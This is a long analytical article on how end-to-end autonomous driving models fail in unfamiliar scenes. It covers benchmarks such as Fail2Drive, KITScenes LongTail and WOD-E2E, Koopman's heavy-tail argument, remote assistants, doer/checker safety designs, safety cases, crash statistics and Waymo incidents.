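TransFuser++ detected a vehicle but still planned to drive towards it at full speed, which suggests that better perception would not prevent every failure. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) investigated this kind of failure in Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia model that writes out its reasoning before it generates a path. The study used Fail2Drive to build pairs of scenes that differed only in whether there was a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead.

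In the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the planned paths hit it. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the numbers the model computes from its camera images before it plans a path. The classifier almost perfectly separated the scenes with an obstacle from the matching scenes without one. The model's numbers therefore contained information about the obstacle, but that information had too little effect on how far the model planned to travel.

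On 120 recorded real drives, deleting the history of the car's recent motion shifted the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras did. The written reasoning had even less influence than the cameras. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped car 8 metres ahead side-on, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

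This looks like the copying problem that imitation learning produces, but in a newer and more capable model. Recordings of good drivers also rarely show a car moving fast towards a stationary obstacle.

CARLA's artificial images could account for some of these errors, so Cercola and colleagues also tested the model in reconstructions of real scenes. When they placed a stationary car 40 metres ahead in 24 of these scenes, the share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five. The starting rate is suspiciously high, however, and the inserted car might have looked unnatural. In a stricter test, they took a car that was already in the recording and made it stop. In 13 of the 24 scenes where the model had to brake to avoid that car, it slowed down too little and hit it. When the other car kept moving, the model never hit it.

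The model was able to brake harder. Without retraining it, the researchers added a mathematical penalty to its path generation for overlapping with the obstacle. When the penalty used the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and the 24 stricter scenes had no collisions. A real car would have to estimate the obstacle's position itself, so the method helps diagnose the fault but does not yet fix it.

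### Has the gap narrowed?

Newer models do better on Fail2Drive. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Bosch, includes several of them in a comparison. Its method, also called BLUE, is a small addition to SimLingo that controls when the model writes out its reasoning. RoG-DAgger, from a separate study, also starts from SimLingo.

| Model | Combined score, familiar | Combined score, changed | Relative drop |
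| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimLingo | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
| BLUE | 84.8 | 65.6 | 22.7% |
| RoG-DAgger | 80.1 | 70.1 | 12.5% |
| TFv6 | 91.7 | 74.8 | 18.4% |
| BevAD | 85.3 | 74.9 | 12.2% |
| BridgeDrive | 93.3 | 78.3 | 16.0% |

The best score on changed routes rose from TransFuser++'s 67.5 to BridgeDrive's 78.3. But BridgeDrive also scored higher on familiar routes, so its relative drop on changed routes (16.0%) is almost the same as TransFuser++'s (16.5%). BevAD's drop is smaller.

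Failure rates are more useful for judging safety. TransFuser++ failed on 21.5% of familiar routes and 38.9% of changed ones, nearly twice the rate. BridgeDrive's failure rate rose fivefold, from 5% to 25%. BridgeDrive failed less often on both kinds of route, but its failure rate on familiar routes understates how often it fails on changed ones by a much larger factor.

*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) achieved its smaller drop by retraining SimLingo on an expert's corrections of its mistakes, as in DAgger. Training on about 51,000 corrective examples raised SimLingo's success rate on the changed routes from 55% to 66%, while its rate on familiar routes hardly moved (79.3% to 80.0%). On fully blocked roads, the retrained model slowed down and stopped, where SimLingo often kept its speed and crashed. The corrective examples did not include fully blocked roads, so the model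 seems to have learned something more general about obstructed paths.

The choice of expert also mattered. Zhong and colleagues found that in the moments before a collision, about 30% of the plans recommended by the usual rule-based expert would still have led to a crash. They gave the expert more evasive paths to choose from, had it take over while a crash was still avoidable, and let it consider only road users that the model's camera could see. The modified expert drove worse than the original but trained a better model. On Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of familiar situations, that model's success rate was 73.5%, compared with 66.7% for one trained with the original expert and simpler takeover rules.

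The corrective examples may not explain all of the improvement, because Zhong and colleagues also replaced the language model inside SimLingo. They report that this replacement made little difference in preliminary tests. Their method requires a simulator in which the model can crash safely.

### Rare scenes from real roads

Recordings of real roads avoid CARLA's artificial graphics, but most tests that use them are open-loop, meaning that the model plans a path from one moment of a recording and no car follows it. The recordings also include only what happened to the car that made them. Cercola and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 on 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead, and 2.5% of its planned paths ran into the object. Most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb, and the situation did not require braking. A developer with only this result would have missed the fault that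 appeared in the simulated scenes.

One way to address this is to collect recordings of unusual scenes deliberately. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) presents KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 scenarios recorded over two years that focuses on road closures, accidents, roadworks, darkness, bad weather and high-speed overtaking. A planned path scores up to 10 points if it resembles an expert's, up to 7 if the speed is wrong, and up to 4 if it is reasonable but does not follow the route instruction. A jerky or winding path loses up to 2 points. Leaving the road scores 1 and crashing scores 0.

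Models that write out their reasoning mostly did better than those that don't, though no model did well:

| Model | Writes out reasoning | Average score (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epona | No | 2.74 |
| UniAD | No | 3.29 |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better, but their follow-up test makes it doubtful that the written reasoning is the cause. When they removed the reasoning, Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2 and AutoVLA improved slightly, and OneVL got slightly worse. The better models' advantage must come mainly from something else, perhaps their training data or design.

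The models also often failed to do what they had written. In a wider group of ten models, even the most consistent one carried out all its stated actions in only half the scenarios. For eight of the ten, a simple program that turned the written actions into a path produced a better path than the model did. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, whose own paths were the best in the group.

Open-loop scores are an imperfect guide to how well a model drives. Wagner and colleagues compared their open-loop score with closed-loop results in CARLA and found a correlation of 0.59, so one accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other.

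### How human raters score a path

Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset uses human judgement because a rare scene may have several acceptable responses. To estimate how rare such scenes are, Xu and colleagues searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs with automatic filters for events such as debris on the road or another vehicle cutting in aggressively. The filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers judged about 30% of those miles truly unusual, or about 0.03% of all the miles logged. The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each.

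In each segment, a rater picks the moment when the critical event becomes visible. Existing software generates up to 64 paths from that moment and then narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12. The rater chooses three, including at least one good response, and scores each out of 10. A path loses 2 points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency.

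A model's path earns the same mark as a rated path if it stays close enough to it. At speeds above about 40 km/h, close enough means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and somewhat more after five. Beyond that the score falls quickly:

score = rating × 0.1^(r − 1)

Here r is the model's error divided by the permitted error, in whichever direction gives the larger ratio. A path that is 1.2 metres to the side of a 10-point path after three seconds has r = 1.2 and scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. The scoring program uses the best match among the three rated paths, averages the results for three and five seconds, and raises any final score below 4 to 4.

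This method is fairer than comparing a model with one recorded driver. A planner called WayNet was among the closest to the recorded paths but scored well below most others on the raters' scale. However, the minimum score of 4 hides severe failures. In the published examples, a path that turned right where every rated path turned left scored 4, and so did a path that ran between two acceptable manoeuvres. An average of 7.96 could come from a model that is fairly good everywhere, or from one that scores 8.4 on 90% of scenes and gets the other 10% completely wrong, scoring 4. The 2025 entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored between 7.54 and 7.99, so their ranking is weak evidence of which one has the fewest severe failures.

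Raters were also told to choose a moment when the recorded vehicle had already begun to react, and a model receives the car's last few seconds of motion. It might therefore score well by continuing a braking manoeuvre that had already started, much as planners can on NAVSIM. WOD-E2E has no matched set of ordinary scenes, so it shows how well models do in rare situations but not how much worse they do there than in ordinary ones.

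LongComp measures that drop in performance on real traffic, but for forecasting instead of driving. Stoler and colleagues found that prediction error rose by 5.0% and 14.7%, which is far milder than the failures in Fail2Drive, and the tests' designs explain much of the difference. They withheld the situations in which movements were hardest to extrapolate, but these all came from ordinary recorded traffic, without the painted walls and crocodiles used in Fail2Drive. A forecast also has no effect on what happens next, so small errors cannot build up as they do when a model drives.

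### Larger models and more data

Training larger models on more driving might reduce failures in unfamiliar scenes. To test this properly, researchers would train one design at several sizes, or on increasing amounts of data, and run every version on the same unfamiliar scenes. The studies here compare different models, which gives much weaker evidence.

A model's size alone does not predict its results. Ling and colleagues list the minimum number of trained parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, for many of the models. SimLingo has at least 300 million and BevAD at least 25 million, yet BevAD's performance fell about half as much on Fail2Drive's changed routes. AutoVLA, with at least 1.5 billion, scored lower on KITScenes LongTail than UniAD, with at least 59 million. But BevAD uses six cameras while SimLingo uses one, and the models learned from different data, so size might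 still help if everything else were the same.

The evidence that more training data helps is mixed. In a test by Xu and colleagues, training on Waymo's rare scenes raised a simple model's score from 7.14 to 7.22, and adding more camera views raised it by another 0.08. They also argue that extra datasets clearly helped the entries that used language models and did little for the others, but this does not fit their leaderboard well. AutoVLA was trained on three datasets and scored 7.56, while HMVLM, which also uses a language model, was trained only on Waymo's and scored 7.74. The best entry, Poutine, used two datasets and scored 7.99, but it was also trained to maximise the raters' score directly.

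RoG-DAgger's developers collected 51,000 examples around the model's own mistakes. The gain from these examples suggests that the choice of data can matter more than the amount.

### Why a benchmark gap is not a crash rate

To turn any of these results into a risk on the road, we would need to know how often the unfamiliar scenes occur:

added failures per million miles = unfamiliar scenes per million miles × added chance of failure in each scene

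Fail2Drive estimates only the last term. At its average of 15 percentage points, a car that met one such scene every 10,000 miles would have 100 × 0.15 = 15 extra failures per million miles. A car that met one every million miles would have 0.15. Human drivers have about 3.3 police-reported crash involvements per million miles, so the same result could mean a serious safety problem or a minor one, depending on how often the car meets such scenes, which the benchmark does not measure. WOD-E2E's 0.03% does not give that frequency, because rare scenes are not necessarily unfamiliar.

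The 15 points are also uncertain for this purpose. They are an average over scenes the designers chose, including some that a real car will probably never encounter, such as a wall with a road painted on it. Many failures would not be crashes. SimLingo's failures, for example, included stopping too far from the line. Fail2Drive also tested research models, whereas a commercial robotaxi may have several kinds of sensor, a separate layer that checks each planned path, and remote staff who help when it stops. Any of these could prevent a failure or turn it into a delay.

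## Koopman's argument that safe driving software is hard to build

A benchmark can measure how often a driving model fails on an unfamiliar scene, but not how many kinds of unfamiliar scene the roads contain. Koopman's argument depends on that number. He thinks public roads produce so many kinds of surprise, each very rare, that a company cannot make its software safe by finding and fixing them one at a time. Assembled from his talks and papers since 2018, the argument runs roughly as follows:

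1. Engineers normally show that software is safe by checking it against written requirements, but nobody writes down what a learned model should recognise.
2. Developers therefore rely on testing, and repair whatever goes wrong.
3. Surprises on the road have a heavy tail, so most kinds will not appear in any affordable amount of testing.
4. A learned model often fails to detect that it has met a surprise.
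5. Testing and repair alone will therefore not make a car acceptably safe, and it needs some other protection, such as help from people.

### Requirements that nobody wrote

Engineers who build an ordinary braking system start from written requirements, for example that the brakes must reach full pressure within a fifth of a second of the driver pressing the pedal. They can point to the code that meets each requirement, test it, and repair it if the test fails. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, builds on this practice. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that the standard implicitly treats a system as safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. (William Widen is a legal scholar at the University of Miami.)

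Learned software does not fit this practice. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) said that machine learning has "no requirements". *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2018) is more careful and calls the requirements implicit in the training data. For the early perception system that had trouble with people in bright yellow clothing, the data amounted to a requirement to detect people in the colours they wore during the recordings. Reviewers could not object to this requirement because nobody had written it down.

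A developer can still write and test requirements for the whole car, such as stopping for a school bus with its stop arm out, so "no requirements" is too strong. But nobody can write complete requirements for recognizing a school bus from every angle and in every light, which is a large part of why engineers use learning.

Human drivers have no written specification either, and a short driving test is enough to license them. But an examiner can assume that a learner will recognise a person in a yellow coat, not that a network will. Koopman and Wagner propose a driving test for the software too, combined with monitoring over the vehicle's life and checks at points inside the system, so that the software passes "the right tests for the right reason". The planner that swerved around roadworks because of the cones had passed for the wrong reason. A modular system's list of objects is a natural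 place for such a check, and a single end-to-end network has fewer places to check.

### Two cars with the same failure rate

In a 2018 talk, Koopman compares two hypothetical cars over a billion miles of testing, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Each car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first car's surprises come from 100 kinds of situation, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The second car's come from 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles.

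If surprises arrive at random, the chance that a given kind does not appear during testing is

chance of staying unseen = e^(−m/M)

where m is the number of miles tested and M is the average number of miles between appearances of that kind. For the car with 100 kinds, this is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. For the car with 100,000 kinds, it is e^(−0.01), or about 99%. Suppose the engineers collect every surprise and repair all the faults at the end:

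| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miles per surprise before testing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Surprises during testing | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Average appearances of each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds seen at least once | almost certainly all | about 1,000 (1%) |
| Miles per surprise after repairs | almost no surprises left | 1.01 million |

Both teams do the same amount of work on the same number of failures, but one eliminates nearly all of its car's failures while the other reduces its car's failure rate by 1%. Halving the failure rate of the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise would take about 69 billion miles of testing. US drivers cover that distance in about eight days, so an enormous fleet could do it, but it would have to meet some 50,000 kinds of surprise on public roads.

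Real roads presumably produce a mixture of common and rare kinds of surprises. If half the surprises came from 50 common kinds and half from 50,000 rare ones, a billion miles of testing and repair would raise the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to about 2.02 million. A second billion would raise it only to 2.04 million. Koopman calls this a ceiling, and it can mislead a developer who sees rapid early progress and expects it to continue.

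For the same reason, judging hazards one by one can miss their combined risk. According to Koopman and Widen, the car industry tends to consider a vehicle safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. A hazard that turns up once in 100 billion miles would easily pass, since US drivers have a fatal crash about once every 91 million miles. But if there are 100,000 such hazards, a vehicle will meet one about every million miles.

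### What each repair achieves

Koopman's example assumes that every repair works, introduces no new fault, and fixes only the kind of surprise that prompted it. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. Failed repairs or new faults would make safe software harder to build than his example suggests, while repairs that also fixed other kinds of surprise would make it easier.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argue in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* and related posts that a developer who relies on road testing alone should reset the mileage count to zero after every repair, because the repair may have broken something else. They also object to developers discounting each failure once it is fixed, because then no number of failures would count against the car.

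Koopman added in 2026 that retraining may not fix even the targeted fault, citing the failed attempts to retrain Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He says the reason is unclear but suspects end-to-end learning, which makes sophisticated behaviour easier to obtain but bad behaviour harder to remove. That explanation only partly fits Waymo, because its software has separate modules, though the company can train them together.

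The example may be too pessimistic, because one repair may fix several kinds of surprise. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 families of 100, and that repairing one member of a family fixes them all. Each family would turn up once every billion miles, so a billion miles of testing would expose about 63% of the families. After repairs, the car would go 2.7 million miles between surprises instead of 1.01 million. Zhong and colleagues' retrained model is some evidence for such families, since it improved on fully blocked roads without any corrective examples of them. The number of kinds of surprise therefore depends partly on the learner. A deer and a crocodile are two kinds for a network that treats each animal separately, but one kind for a network that brakes for any large animal.

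Simulation lets engineers test software over more miles, but they can't learn from it which unexpected events to simulate. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that someone still has to observe the rare events on real roads, although the car that records them can have a human driver. Repeating the same simulated tests until the software passes removes only the faults those tests can find.

### How heavy is the tail?

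Nobody seems to have counted the kinds of surprise on public roads. Koopman's 2018 slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". In 2024 he and Widen wrote only that finding enough hazards before release might be impossible if the hazards have a heavy-tailed distribution. By 2026 he expected a heavy tail, but he had no measurement to support this.

Other researchers make similar claims, also without proof. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which turns dashcam videos into simulated scenes, describes driving scenarios as heavy-tailed even within a fixed operational design domain, because each extra hour of driving yields mostly common ones. Its main example is roadworks, which can combine rare objects, layouts and behaviour. Koopman's example depends on whether roadworks are one kind of surprise or thousands.

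The label "long tail" can also cover fairly ordinary driving. To choose part of their KITScenes LongTail dataset, Wagner and colleagues ranked the scenario types in an older dataset by frequency and set a cut-off at 80% of the total. Night driving and lane changes counted as long-tail under that rule. This is a reasonable way to build a dataset, but it has little to do with events that nobody foresaw. Xu and colleagues classed 0.03% of Waymo's logged miles as rare and challenging, but that figure doesn't show whether those miles contain 100 kinds of event or 100,000.

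The evidence is better for a different heavy tail, in the size of deviations from usual driving. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined recorded movements of human-driven and automated vehicles. They found that a power law describes the random variation in driving behaviour much better than a bell curve does, with an average fit (R²) of about 0.97. Very large deviations are far more likely under a power law than under a bell curve, so a simulator that uses bell curves will produce too few dangerous moments. But this tail does not imply a huge number of different kinds of event, because braking ten times harder than usual is still an extreme case of a familiar behaviour.

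Developers could test Koopman's premise with their logs by checking how often a new failure is of a kind they have already seen. In his example, the car with 100 kinds of failure would produce mostly repeats after the first few hundred failures. For the car with 100,000 kinds, about 995 of the first 1,000 failures would be of a new kind. Statisticians can estimate from such counts how much risk remains unseen, though the estimate would depend on how finely developers sorted the failures.

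### What the claim predicts

Koopman's wide definition of an edge case also weakens his argument here. If every mistake without an equipment fault is an edge case, then "there will always be edge cases" means only that cars will always make mistakes. That is also true of the best human driver, and it implies nothing about how often the mistakes will happen.

His earlier definition was narrower. In 2019, he, Kane and Black described an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention and stops being an edge case once engineers have dealt with it. This definition at least allows for mistakes that don't involve edge cases, but it also guarantees that any remaining edge cases are unsolved, however few there are.

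The claim is more useful when stated as forecasts that could turn out wrong. If Koopman is right, new failures should keep differing from old ones, failures per mile should fall slowly even as fleets collect far more data, and companies should keep needing people to help their cars. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) forecasts that companies will not completely remove the human driver this decade, and probably not in the next.

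Koopman is less convincing when he infers from robotaxi news that the cars do not yet handle enough edge cases. A growing fleet will have more incidents even if its incident rate stays the same. Expanding into new cities could also raise the rate, but counting news stories does not distinguish this effect from fleet growth.

### Does a car have to recognise a surprise?

*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, the abstract of Koopman's 2018 position paper, calls for cars that can handle unfamiliar situations and detect when they are in one. Learned software often fails to detect them because it can remain confident on scenes unlike its training data.

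A car may not need to understand an unexpected situation, however, if it responds cautiously enough. Koopman, for example, once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle, and slowed down because something felt wrong. Only then did he notice that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he could not see. Driving between the person and the dog would have snagged the leash.

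In the heavy-tail example, one cautious response can cover thousands of kinds of surprise. If slowing down or stopping prevented harm in 90% of surprises, the distance between unsafe surprises would rise from 1 million miles to 10 million, whether there were 100 kinds or 100,000. The number of kinds matters only if a developer has to fix each one separately. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that there may be technical ways to achieve acceptable safety despite a heavy tail.

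Something still has to trigger the caution. A rule to brake for any solid object would work for an overturned boat or an escaped cow, but not for the yellow tape around an emergency scene. Koopman and Widen suggest that a car might correctly classify the tape as flimsy plastic that could not damage the car, but miss that the tape means "keep out". Making the trigger more sensitive brings back false alarms.

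Stopping can also be dangerous. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, give an example based on a real robotaxi crash. The robotaxi began a left turn across the path of a speeding vehicle that it predicted would turn off. When the vehicle did not turn, the robotaxi stopped in its lane and the two collided. A stationary robotaxi can also block a fire engine. Slowing down when unsure is a good default for a car approaching a strange scene, but a much less good one for a car already in the middle of a junction.

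### Help from people elsewhere

Robotaxi companies already use people to handle some surprises. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, lists Zoox staff who suggest paths and Cruise staff who helped to identify objects. He considers this a sensible approach as long as companies treat it as part of the safety system, and he sets four conditions for it to work:

- The car has to detect that it needs help.
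- The assistant has to understand the situation, including what happened before the call. A live view may not show that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or whether the person on the ground tripped or was hit.
- The assistant needs enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem.
- The company has to keep dangerous mistakes by assistants rare through training, qualification and monitoring, because the car often cannot correct them.

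A failure at any of these steps can make the whole process fail. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the process would succeed only about 81% of the time. But the steps are probably not independent. Koopman warns that a power cut could confuse many cars at once and leave too few assistants to answer them.

Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex scene. At 40 km/h, a car travels more than 100 metres in ten seconds. Remote help is therefore useful mainly to a car that has already stopped or is moving slowly, and the car's own software has to slow or stop it safely first.

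The companies describe the arrangement differently. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven developers, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, all seven replied that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Several added that a car that loses contact with its assistant is designed to reach a safer state, typically by pulling over. The transport newsletter Changing Lanes defends Waymo's system as closer to air traffic control than to remote driving, because the assistants supply context and the software decides whether to use it.

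Koopman agrees that nobody is steering Waymo's cars from an overseas office, but argues in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* that an assistant who decides whether a light is red is doing part of the driving task. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* also rejects the claim that the car is always responsible for its own driving, because a car is not a legal person and cannot be responsible for anything.

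Koopman has the stronger argument on safety. Software can reject advice that conflicts with something it has detected, such as an instruction to drive into a visible wall. But when it asks a question because it could not work out the answer, it has little basis for checking the reply. The Senator's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from an assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. This shows that the software sometimes accepts bad advice, but one case is not enough to estimate how often.

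Outsiders don't know how much the cars depend on this help. All seven companies refused to tell the Senator how often assistants intervene. A fall in requests per mile would be some of the best evidence against Koopman's forecast, provided the cars were still requesting help when they needed it.

### A simple program that checks the learned one

In a 2018 talk, Koopman proposed splitting the software into a "doer" and a "checker". The doer is the learned part, which plans the driving and doesn't have to be trusted. The checker is a short conventional program with written requirements, which engineers develop much more rigorously than the doer. It contains a simple description of what is safe, called a safety envelope, and takes over if the doer is about to leave that envelope.

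A basic envelope might require that the car can always stop within the clear distance ahead:

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the car's speed, t is the delay before it brakes, and a is how hard it brakes. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 7.5 + 18.75, or about 26 metres, to stop. If the learned planner's output would keep the car at that speed towards a van 27 metres away, the checker will brake before the gap falls below 26 metres. The checker doesn't use any information about how the planner produced its path, so engineers can verify it without understanding the network.

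This kind of checker could have rejected some of the plans that failed in the controlled tests, such as TransFuser++'s plan to continue at full speed towards a vehicle it had detected.

On a real road, the checker usually has to get the van's position from learned perception. If perception misses a cyclist, the checker will calculate that the road is clear and approve the plan. Koopman's slides list conventional testing for the control software and the doer/checker design for planning, but only question marks for perception. A second sensor such as lidar can help the checker find solid objects, but it won't help distinguish a road worker's stop sign from a fixed one, because the difference between them is not about distance.

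Engineers also have to leave some safe manoeuvres out of the envelope to keep its rules easy to verify, so the checker will sometimes brake unnecessarily. When it intervenes, it needs a safe response to fall back on, which is not always a stop. According to its abstract, Koopman's 2022 keynote, *Autonomous Vehicles and Software Safety Engineering*, explains a design pattern for machine-learning safety "and why it's not enough".

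### Making the case for safety

Since no single test or program can establish whether a car is safe, Koopman wants developers to assemble a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim might be that a car is safe enough for driverless taxi service in one city. Narrower claims would support it, such as the claim that the car detects pedestrians reliably, and each would have its own evidence. Writing this out lets a sceptical reader find gaps in the evidence, such as pedestrian tests that included nobody wearing yellow.

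UL 4600 is a US standard for such cases and grew out of safety work at Carnegie Mellon that Koopman was part of. It differs from an older standard, ISO 21448, in how it treats hazards that nobody has found yet. ISO 21448 covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) quotes its requirement that developers demonstrate "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. Koopman and Widen object that this assumes developers can do so before release. If the tail is heavy, substantial risk may remain.

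UL 4600 allows for more doubt at release. It requires developers to keep measuring safety performance indicators, which show whether the claims in the safety case still hold, and to use what they learn to improve the design. It also strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, which would show whether 100,000 individually negligible risks are significant together.

UL 4600 leaves many decisions to the developer, including what "safe" means in the safety case. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that the standard does not prescribe how to test perception. The draft examined in the review requires developers to support a claim that perception works acceptably with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. Those rates are averages, so a system could have an excellent overall detection rate and still miss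 nearly everyone who stands next to a pole. Koopman's 2018 slides show a perception system that missed a person standing next to a light pole and another that missed someone in front of a dark vehicle. UL 4600 is also voluntary, and Koopman and Widen remark that US carmakers do not have to follow their own industry's safety standards.

Waymo builds its own safety case. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes UL 4600 as a suggested standard that sets goals without dictating a method. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises Waymo's later framework as layered, credible and dynamic. Waymo defines hazards and criteria for acceptable risk in several layers, and uses a Case Credibility Assessment to review whether its claims, arguments and evidence are trustworthy. In the dynamic part,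 Waymo treats safety as something that emerges during development, becomes an acceptable prediction and then earns growing confidence.

That last idea is close to Koopman's position. Both treat the decision to release a car as a forecast that later driving could refute, and Waymo's framework aims at the absence of unreasonable risk, a broader goal than beating the average human driver. They differ more over who should check the forecast, since the credibility assessment is Waymo's own procedure and Koopman wants independent checks. A description of the framework also reveals little about how strong the evidence is for any particular car. The heavy tail affects both approaches, because neither UL 4600 nor Waymo's framework can supply evidence about a hazard nobody has thought of. At best, they make a company look for such hazards and react quickly when one appears.

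### Low crash rates and what an average hides

The obvious objection to Koopman's argument is that some driverless cars already crash less often than human drivers. IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* points out that anyone can download the reports of serious incidents.

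When a reader raised this tension, Koopman replied that nobody will know the overall effect on safety at scale for years. Until then, he expects society to judge robotaxis incident by incident, whether or not that is the best way to minimise harm. He also called Waymo's claims overstated and said they would not apply to other companies even if true.

Koopman's own example removes much of the apparent conflict. Human-driven vehicles are involved in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. If every surprise caused such a crash and the car had no others, a car facing 100,000 kinds of surprise would crash only once every 1.01 million miles, less than a third as often as human-driven vehicles, even with almost no hope of improving through patches. A heavy tail limits how fast patching can improve a car, but it does not determine how safe the car is to begin with. A low crash rate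 therefore refutes the idea that edge cases must cause robotaxis to have more ordinary crashes than human drivers. It does not show that developers have dealt with the tail, since cars facing 100 or 100,000 kinds of surprise start with the same crash rate.

Koopman and Widen have a stronger reply, which is that cars in a fleet can fail together because they all run the same software. Human drivers make their mistakes more independently. One bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company reversed it, and a power cut could present hundreds of cars with the same unfamiliar junctions on the same evening. A forecast based on past crashes can miss such an event if it has not happened yet.

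They also argue that lower average risk would not be enough even if everyone agreed on the figure. They set six criteria for acceptable safety:

| Criterion | What a good average could hide |
| --- | --- |
| Less risk than human drivers in comparable cars and conditions | The robotaxis are new and drive in fair weather, while the average human drives a 12-year-old car in all weathers |
| No shift of risk onto vulnerable people | Deaths halve, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus |
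| Almost no negligent driving | Pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but all the rest happen when a car rolls through a stop sign |
| Conformity with industry safety standards | Deaths are too rare to measure at release, and the company's forecast rests on weak engineering |
| No unreasonable risk from any particular behaviour | The car repeats one dangerous fault that would justify a recall |
| Attention to ethics and fairness | The company tests immature cars in disadvantaged areas, or lets test drivers take the blame for its failures |

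Comparing the software with human drivers is already difficult. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest, so a fleet could look several times safer than people just by driving on safer roads. Better equipment can mislead in the same way. Suppose a company's cars have 10% fewer deaths than average only because they all have automatic emergency braking, and a person driving the same car would do better than the computer. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite Noah Goodall (2023), who estimated that the adjusted crash rate of cars with a driver assistance feature was 11% higher with the feature on than off, even though the cars did much better than the US average.

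They would also count crashes in which the other driver was at fault. If robotaxis brake for no visible reason, people may run into the back of them twice as often as into other cars. The law would usually blame the driver behind, but the robotaxis' behaviour would still have caused many of the collisions.

The criteria about vulnerable people and negligence are harder to defend on safety grounds alone. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Keeping it off the road to protect the pedestrians would result in 900 more deaths overall. Researchers at the RAND Corporation argued instead in 2017 for deploying automated vehicles as soon as they are somewhat safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen accept that their constraints might reduce the overall benefit, but reply that the law does not excuse a negligent death because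 the driver has saved other people. That is a good account of how courts treat individuals. They have less evidence for their prediction that the public will reject a fleet that saves lives but shifts the risk. The survey they cite found that people might tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but it concerned how much safer the cars should be, not who should bear the remaining risk.

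## What incidents and recalls show

If Koopman is right, robotaxis will keep failing in new ways, and fixing one failure will do little to prevent the next. Incident records are a partial test of this, because they describe what a car did and often what the company changed afterwards. Most of the detailed US records are about Waymo.

A US company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to recall them and file a report with NHTSA. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so in a recall it usually updates the software or limits where the cars drive, and takes few cars out of service. Waymo writes the recall reports that NHTSA publishes, so the causes given in them are the company's own account, not an independent investigator's findings.

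### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a news report. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

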